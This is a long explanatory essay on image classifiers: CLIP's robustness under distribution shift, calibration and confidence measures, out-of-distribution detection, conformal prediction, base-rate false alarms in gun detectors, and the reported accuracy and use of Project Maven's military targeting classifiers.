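*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), reports that CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) reports that one version of CLIP scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' straight-line fit predicts about 54% on ImageNetV2 for an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet score, so this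 version of CLIP has an effective robustness of about 7 points.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the size of its training set (400 million images), the kind of images in it, the use of captions instead of category labels, the use of text prompts when classifying, and the loss function, which rewards matching each image to its own caption. Fang and colleagues tested these differences one by one.

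To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one set of networks on the captions and another on the ordinary labels, using the same photographs. Both sets fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted tests, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. These networks were weak (the captions gave 31.5% on ImageNet at best, without added templates), so the result might not carry over to a large model. But the reverse experiment gave a consistent result. Starting from about 15 million captioned Flickr images, they trained a network on the images alone, then taught it categories by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness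 was similar.

Changing the prompts or the loss function made no real difference. Dataset size alone did not either, since earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves a model on the same line. The remaining explanation is the choice of images, and Fang and colleagues credit their diversity. This is plausible, but the experiments compared whole collections and did not measure diversity itself.

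CLIP may do well on such tests simply because its 400 million training images from the web include pictures that look like the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked this on LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size. They found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on drawings with a close match in its training data.

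They then removed the lookalikes and retrained. For each test picture, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted everything in a slimmed-down LAION that was more similar than that. After this, the test was as unfamiliar to CLIP as it was to an ImageNet classifier, by their measure of similarity. Each row shows CLIP's accuracy before and after removing the lookalikes of that test:

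| Test | Images removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Training images that closely resemble the test images explain a little of CLIP's success on drawings and art, but they have no visible effect on its results on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. An ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet score would get about 14% on the drawings, so CLIP kept most of its advantage when those training images were removed.

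The deletion removed drawings of dogs that resembled those in the test but left plenty of other drawings, so the result does not show that CLIP can handle drawings without training on any. A sequel, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), trained CLIP on about 57 million natural photographs with no drawings or art, and its accuracy on such pictures suffered at every scale tested. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs examples of a style, but not near-copies of the test images. If the same holds for places, a network that classifies hospital slides would need slides from many laboratories more than slides from the one where it will work. That is a guess, and the pathology models that still reveal which hospital a slide came from are a reason to be careful with it.

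CLIP's good results here also don't make it immune to context. It lost far more when an editing model moved objects onto new backgrounds.

It is hard to say how well the strongest models of 2026 do on these tests. Researchers still use the tests, and *U-JEPA* (November 2026) evaluates on ImageNetV2 and several related sets. But the CLIP scores above are for a model from 2021 and don't show the current limit. A new score for a leading commercial model would also be hard to interpret, because ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet have been public since 2019 and outsiders can't repeat the deletion experiment when a company doesn't disclose its training data.

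### From the size of a loss to its cause

Measuring how much a program loses from a change of context takes some care, because the new images may also be harder for any program. A program trained to find the heads of wheat plants in European fields may do worse in North America because it hasn't trained on fields there, or because North American wheat may grow more densely and be harder to pick out. To separate these causes, *WILDS* trained a second program on a mixture that included some North American pictures and tested it on the remaining North American ones. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the program trained without them, so about 14 points of the loss came from not having trained on North American fields.

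The Camelyon17 comparison lacks this control. Its accuracies of 93.2% and 70.3% come from different hospitals' slides, so part of the 23-point gap might be due to harder slides at the new hospital. It also includes only one new hospital, and accuracy at another could be much higher or lower. These problems matter less for the wildlife cameras, because the dataset's makers split hundreds of cameras at random, so neither group should be harder than the other.

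Finding the cause of a failure usually takes an extra step that changes one thing. Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures, and Zech and colleagues worked out how well a classifier could score knowing only which hospital each image came from. Without such a step, a natural test can only show which causes are more likely. But a hospital may not need to know the cause to decide whether to trust a classifier. Testing it on 400 of the hospital's own labelled images, chosen at random, would put an accuracy of around 70% within about 4.5 points either way. That is enough to catch a loss like the one on Camelyon17 before any patient depends on the result. To fix the problem, the hospital would still have to find out whether the dye, the scanner or the patients are responsible.

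## Whether classifiers know when they are unsure

A wrong label does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because the system can then pass the image to a person. Facebook relied on confidence scores when it showed posts with uncertain labels to fewer people instead of deleting them. But this safeguard fails if the score stays high when the label is wrong, as reportedly happened at Kenwood High School, where a mislabelled crisp packet scored 90%.

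### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{label is right}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

With a finite number of test images, hardly any two labels have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group labels with similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

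$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures. Its average confidence is 95% on 60 of them, and 51 of those labels (85%) are right. Its average confidence is 70% on the other 40, and 26 of those labels (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

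A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. This classifier got 77 of 100 labels right. If it gave every label a confidence of 77%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help identify the 23 wrong labels. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Giving every label the same confidence results in an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

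### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017 to 2019

The idea that neural networks are overconfident owes much to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, a small network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%, and its confidence was usually too high. One likely reason is that a large network has more capacity to keep lowering the cross-entropy on its training pictures by raising its confidence. Late in one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the same test pictures.

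Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a simple correction, worked best on image tasks. It divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out pictures. In the chicken example from the first section, a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence from 69% to 52% and leave the label unchanged. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

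The held-out pictures came from the training distribution, though, and the correction did not work as well on pictures from other distributions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested ResNets on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. With temperature scaling, the ECE stayed low for mild distortions but rose significantly for strong ones.

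Ensembles did better. Each one averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights, though five networks gave most of the benefit. The extra size of an ensemble does not explain the improvement, because single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence need not fall as inputs become stranger. They studied networks built from ReLUs, a common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and its scores are linear functions of the input within each region. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually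 enters an outermost region and stays there. The gaps between the scores then grow in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax computes confidence from those gaps alone, so for almost every $x$ the confidence in one category approaches 100%.

The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights, but Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to photographs, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. A photo of a cow on a beach is also not "far away" in this sense, since its pixel values are ordinary. The proof does show that this common design has no built-in tendency to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

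### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, as when a blurred shape could be a cat or a dog. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training pictures would not reduce it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the training data included nothing similar to the image. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more pictures would reduce.

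Softmax divides all the confidence among the known categories, so it has no separate output for unfamiliarity. An even split between cat and dog could mean that the picture is blurred or that it shows a fox.

An ensemble offers a way to separate the two. Write $H$ for entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread, and $p_m$ for the probabilities from network $m$ of $M$. The entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar p$ is

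$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+I$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, which estimates ambiguity. The second, $I$, measures how much the predictions differ, which estimates uncertainty due to lack of training data. If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, the total is 1 bit, all of it ambiguity. If one network gives 99% to cat and the other gives 99% to dog, the average prediction is still 50% each and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's own prediction has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the remaining 0.92 bits come from the difference between the two predictions.

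This works only if the networks make different mistakes, and networks that learned the same shortcut may not. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, pasted handwritten digits onto small photographs. During training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to identify the digit. The test shuffled the backgrounds among the digits. With eight backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With four, which made the shortcut easier to learn, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With the fewest backgrounds, nearly every prediction followed the background, and the ensemble made no difference.

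These gains also came from training with squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, the largest gain was 5.3 points. Hidayat measured accuracy, not confidence, but the result bears fairly directly on confidence. If every network follows the background, they all agree, which looks like certainty. This fits the earlier finding that ImageNet networks trained from 50 different random seeds shared most of their weakness on altered pictures.

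### Newer classifiers can be underconfident

Large networks tend to be overconfident, but some newer kinds are not. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found vision transformers better calibrated than their predecessors. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found all three underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, compared with 3.8 for an older vision transformer that was right 81.8% of the time.

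On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, the ECE of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points, as the earlier studies would suggest, while the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points. The fall is probably due to two errors cancelling rather than to better self-assessment under shift. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its average confidence on ordinary photographs was about 77%. If its accuracy then fell to 77% on harder pictures, its average confidence would match its accuracy without having changed at all. Hekler and colleagues give essentially this explanation, since distortion also raised the newer networks' confidence relative to their accuracy, though by less than in the older networks.

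Correcting the underconfidence can therefore backfire. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but on the most distorted pictures it left EVA's ECE 3.4 points higher than without the correction. The researchers also retrained the newer designs on pictures of skin lesions. The models' calibration error then grew along with their classification error, as in older networks, so the newer designs' advantage seems to come from training on huge numbers of similar photographs rather than from the design itself.

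*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 420 models trained on eight tasks and uses real shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and camera sites. The best-calibrated classifiers under shift were ensembles of models that started from foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

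For single networks, engineers got good results by fitting the temperature on ordinary held-out pictures plus about a tenth as many photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task. The textures helped even with medical scans, presumably because they raised the temperature and made the classifier less confident about everything. However, they often worsened calibration on familiar images, and in ensembles they usually did harm.

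Confidence can remain far from accuracy even after a correction designed for covariate shift. In one of the harder tests in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), the paper's method reduced a small digit classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on photographs of house numbers from 61.9% to 21.5%.

### Confidence stated in words

A vision-language model can output a confidence level with its answer, such as "90% sure". The model generates this number as text, so the number may not match the probabilities it computes for the words of its answer.

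Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two using photographs of food and four possible answers. The model was Qwen2-VL-2B, which is small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% under every condition, including one in which it did slightly worse than guessing:

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of internal probability |
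|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderately dark | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous used about 100 photographs per condition, so the first row depends on a single wrong answer and is very weak evidence. The glare and moderately dark rows are better evidence that the internal probability is more useful, though they contain only about 13 and 8 errors. Neither signal worked well on very dark photographs, where accuracy fell by 77 points while the average internal probability fell by about 6. A simple brightness check before classification would have caught more of these errors than any confidence threshold.

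Larger models have had similar trouble. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained overconfident on noisy, blurred and compressed images. Those models are several generations old, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidences for what it sees and for its reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model's stated confidence depends on the answer it is given for. They replaced the model's answer with a different one and asked for its confidence again. The confidence barely changed in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 58% to 72% before the calibration training.

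Two different answers to a maths question cannot both be right, so a model that was judging its answer should often have changed its confidence. Replacing the model's written description of the image gave similar results, but this is weaker evidence because the model still had the image and could reasonably ignore a description that contradicted it.

Neither model's confidence fell consistently after it wrote something that expressed doubt, either. When the untrained model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases. Yet a larger version of the calibrated model had an ECE of only 8.1%. It may have learned roughly how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, which is enough for a low ECE, just as a constant 77% was in the example above. The tests covered small models and mostly mathematical questions, so it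 is unclear how far the results apply to naming objects.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Engineers can also use the confidence score, without calibrating it, to reject images that do not belong to any known category. The simplest method, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, is to reject an image if its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which was badly misleading if taken at face value. But a randomly chosen digit had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

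Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers that feed its last layer. A common version records the average features $\mu_c$ of each category $c$ in training and measures how far a new image's features $e(x)$ are from the nearest average:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within categories, so a difference counts for less in a direction where training images varied a lot. The detector rejects images whose distance is above a threshold.

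Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither softmax confidence nor feature distance measures whether an image comes from a different distribution. Softmax confidence indicates which known label fits best, while feature distance measures whether the image produces unusual features. Training a network only to separate known categories doesn't require it to learn the features needed to detect a different distribution.

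For example, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives dogs much the same features as cats, because its training never required it to tell the two apart. The distance method had an AUC of 0.537 at separating dogs from the known categories, barely better than chance. A detector that relies on confidence can also make the opposite error and reject a familiar kind of image. An ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects has more than one reasonable label, so the classifier is unsure and the detector may reject the photograph as unfamiliar.

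Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of images from unknown categories also passed. This is far worse than the 2016 results, largely because several of the newer test sets contain images that are harder to tell apart from familiar ones.

Detection of unfamiliar images improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and its error was still over 5% with a very large network trained on web-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible detector might find differences that theirs missed. Still, a detector in real use would have to find those differences without having seen the unfamiliar images.

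Adding an "anything else" category helps only when the examples in it resemble the unfamiliar objects that appear later. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

Theory points the same way. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a condition that must hold if any algorithm is to learn detection from familiar images alone. Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar images in use, and $R_{\text{in}}$, $R_{\text{out}}$ and $R$ the error rates of a classifier $h$ on familiar images, unfamiliar images and the mixture. Then

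$$\inf_h R(h)=(1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

The condition requires that a single classifier can do as well on the mixture as using the best classifier for familiar images and the best one for unfamiliar images separately. Overlap breaks this condition. Suppose half the images are unfamiliar, and a fifth of each half look exactly like images in the other half. A classifier that accepts everything can be perfect on familiar images, and one that rejects everything is perfect on unfamiliar ones, so using each on its own half gives zero error. But any single classifier gets at least 10% of the mixture wrong.

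*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that several of the impossibility results no longer hold if the number of training images needed is allowed to depend on the distribution. An engineer could then succeed with enough images, but could not know in advance how many are enough.

### A familiar object in a strange place

Out-of-context images are especially hard for these detectors because every part of the picture may be familiar. If a network's features record only the ground, a cow on sand has the same features as a camel on sand. Both images then have the same distance to the camel average and the same softmax output, so no threshold on either measure can separate them. The classifier labels the cow "camel" and the detector accepts it.

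A network that also uses the animal's outline does only slightly better. In the two-cue example, the best classifier was 77% confident when the outline and the ground conflicted and 99% confident when they agreed. Conflicts made up 18.5% of the training photographs, so a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must also accept images classified with 77% confidence. Every photograph mislabelled after the backgrounds are reversed therefore passes the test.

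Detecting the strange setting would not fully solve the problem, because the classifier should still label the cow correctly. Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs can also make its labels less accurate. Li and colleagues used a method called outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated pictures. The network got better at rejecting most kinds of unknown object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known objects fell by more than 10%.

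### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. To get a 90% guarantee, an engineer might take 99 labelled images not used in training. For each image, the engineer computes a score, such as 1 minus the probability that softmax gave to the right label, and then finds the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If it is 0.85, every label with a probability of at least 0.15 goes into the set for a new image. The picture with 69% for chicken, 21% for cat and 10% for dog would get the set {chicken, cat}.

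The guarantee for a new image $x$ with label $y$ and set $C(x)$ is

$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 10%. The reason is simple. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The classifier does not have to be calibrated or even accurate. A poor one just produces larger sets.

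A shift removes the guarantee because the new scores no longer rank like the old ones. For the two-cue cow and camel classifier, with plenty of labelled photographs, a 90% guarantee gives a threshold of 77%. Each set contains only the label associated with the ground in the photograph. The sets include the right label for 95% of photographs under training conditions, but for only 5% when the backgrounds are reversed.

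Coverage falls less with a stricter guarantee. If the engineer requires 99%, the sets contain both "cow" and "camel" whenever the cues conflict, and coverage after the reversal falls only to about 86%. However, more than four in five sets then contain both labels and are useless for telling the animals apart.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Even before any shift, the sets with a 90% guarantee never contained the right label for an animal on the wrong ground. If an image shows something outside the list of categories, no set can contain the right label.

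### Rare guns and false alarms

Prior shift can make a confidence score wrong even when each category looks the same as in training. Suppose a detector learned from images of which half showed guns, and it is well calibrated on that mix. It gives a new image a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a gun. Now suppose that only 1 in 10,000 images in use shows a gun. By Bayes' rule, the odds have to change in proportion to how common guns are:

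$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1/9999}{1/1}=\frac{9}{9999}$$

The corrected probability is 9/10,008, or about 0.09%. For an even chance of a gun, the detector's original score would have to be 99.99%.

These numbers are only an illustration. Omnilert's training mix and the rate at which guns appear in front of its cameras are not publicly known, so 0.09% is not an estimate of the chance that Taki Allen was holding a gun. The company may already adjust its scores. The calculation also assumes that guns and harmless objects look the same in use as they did in training, and differences in lighting or camera angle could easily make that false.

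Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. It moves a two-way score closer to 50% or further from it, but never to the other side, so no temperature can turn 90% into 0.09%. To make the correction, the engineer has to know or estimate how common guns are where the classifier is used.

By the same arithmetic, a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million images show guns, a detector that catches 99% of guns and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other images would give 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only 9% of the alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

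A high AUC can hide this problem because AUC does not depend on how rare the target is. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used confidence to find a digit classifier's mistakes, the AUC was 0.97. But the classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of digits, and only about 48% of the labels the method flagged were wrong, averaged over the possible thresholds.

When a detector has only two categories, such as gun and no gun, correcting its scores for how rare guns are changes each image's probability but not how the images rank. The correction could stop a school from treating a 90% score as near-certainty, but a crisp packet that scored higher than a real gun would still rank above it.

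## Classification in war

Military image classifiers, like school gun detectors, have to detect rare targets among many harmless objects. They may also have to work in places missing from their training data, against people who are trying not to be recognised. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that armies relying on AI will therefore need more human judgment. Their argument covers every military use of AI, from supply to strategy, and image recognition is a good test of it.

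### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

The two scholars set out the steps most plainly in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so a program that labels a shape in a satellite picture "tank" is making a prediction. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how much worse it is to hit a bus than to let a tank escape. The argument then runs as follows:

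1. Machine prediction works well only with plentiful, relevant data that nobody has tampered with.
2. A machine can act alone only if people can specify their judgment in advance.
3. War seldom meets either condition, because reliable data are sparse and aims are disputed or change.
4. When prediction becomes cheaper, judgment becomes more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.
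5. Opponents will therefore try to corrupt the data and undermine the judgment.

For a classifier, judgment sets the threshold. Let $C_w$ be the cost of a wrongful strike and $C_m$ the cost of missing a real target. If an object is a real target with probability $p$, striking has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)\,C_w < p\,C_m$, or

$$p>\frac{C_w}{C_w+C_m}$$

The probability threshold for a strike depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed target. It is 99% if a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Training pictures contain no information about how bad either error is.

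Goldfarb and Lindsay use the two conditions to sort military tasks:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims easy to define** | Machines do well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Aims hard to define** | People and machines work together (intelligence) | People do better (strategy) |

A classifier used to find tanks in a country missing from its training images belongs in the top right cell. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI benefits from stable institutions and many opportunities for training, whereas wars are rare and unpredictable.

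### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The name now also covers Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining these detections with other intelligence on a map.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, states that human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven's accuracy fell to around 30% in snow.

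The drop from 60% to 30% in snow is consistent with Maven's training pictures having come largely from deserts. But the evidence is limited, because the published accounts give no sample size, false-alarm rate, or human score in snow. People probably also do worse when snow covers a tank, so some of the drop probably comes from the pictures being harder, not just unfamiliar.

Accounts also differ on where the low accuracy figure applies. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, told The Wire China that accuracy collapsed to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) puts accuracy below 30% in deserts where weather can abruptly change the landscape. The desert figure is odd for a system trained on deserts, and may be the snow figure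 attached to the wrong terrain.

Manson said that Maven's staff struggled to test the algorithms, partly because they had no baseline for human performance, and that they considered comparisons with analysts unequal because a program can search far more territory. If 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly over a region, analysts who have time to search a tenth of it and find 84% of the vehicles there will find 84. A program that searches the whole region and finds 60% will find 600.

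But someone then has to check the program's detections. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. At that rate, the 600 real vehicles would come with more than 600 false detections. Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

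Frank Whitworth, the head of the US agency that runs much of Maven, gave a far more favourable account in May 2024, claiming that its models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). He may have meant newer models or easier images than Bloomberg's sources did. Outsiders can't tell without the test data, and the military does not seem to have published a newer comparison with people. In March 2026, Manson gave a mixed account in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), saying that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones that the US was developing to attack without a human pilot.

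### Retraining in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans brought in more satellites, collected pictures of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. The scores then began to recover, Manson told The Wire China, though she gave no final figure.

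A good part of the drop probably came from missing training data. The recovery is the best evidence for this, because retraining would have done little if snow had simply made tanks too hard to see. Better satellite coverage may explain some of the improvement.

By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. According to Kraus, it sent 70 on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on its busiest day. These counts don't measure how many of the locations were correct. The Kyiv Independent reported that The New York Times had described Maven's results in Ukraine as mixed.

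Ukraine has since collected its own data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of battlefield footage. This is evidence against the claim that wartime data are sparse, at least in a long war where both sides fly drones constantly and many of the same vehicles keep appearing.

Footage still needs labels. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled swear words on the images. The US now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Retraining also takes time, and Manson points out that an army most wants speed in the opening days of a war. So the premise about data holds best at the start of a war and in short wars.

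### Narrower tasks at sea

The US has also tried to collect the data before a war starts. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels, and by 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson said accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

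Military planners have suggested to Manson that modest accuracy could be enough at sea. If commanders declare part of the ocean a war zone and civilian ships have time to leave, an algorithm might only need to detect that something is there. In the threshold formula, clearing the area raises $p$ for every remaining object and makes a wrongful strike on a civilian less likely.

This is an exception to the claim that war rarely suits automation, but people must first do the hard part, which is to draw the boundary, warn the ships and keep track of their own vessels. If a fishing boat stays behind, an algorithm that only detects "something" can't tell it from a target. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument allows for automation wherever people can specify their judgment in advance, as they can here but not in a city full of civilians.

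### Strikes in which AI may have played a part

None of the public evidence on the following strikes establishes that an image classifier gave a wrong label.

During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. Shabibi (2026) recounts the attack in *Maven's dawn*, drawing on Manson's book and earlier interviews. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If Barakat's account is right, the label "vehicle" was still correct, and the mistake was in deciding what the vehicle was doing there. That decision is closer to what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment, and a more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented the mistake.

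Official inquiries have revealed little about the role of AI. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. A senior official had said at the time that Maven helped find the targets of that night's strikes. The military first told Airwars that its internal investigation found no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they had not examined the technology used to select targets. A military can't calculate a classifier's error rate in use unless it records whether the classifier contributed to each strike.

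The deadliest case is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 157 people, according to a UN mission. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved. Maven draws on about 179 data feeds, so even if it did recommend the site, image recognition may not have been at fault. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that US Central Command has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence.

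Shabibi also compared periods before and after Maven's introduction in Somalia and found more civilian harm afterward, with no evidence that the system reduced it. This is a reason to doubt promises that such systems will make war less harmful to civilians, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign.

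### Does judgment become more important?

In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (March 2026), Lindsay maintains that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. Barisha and the effort to retrain Maven both fit this view. But Whitworth has said that 20 people using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, software replaced a lot of human work. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that each of the remaining 20 now matters more. That may be true, but their argument would then hold whether or not software replaced people, which makes it hard to test.

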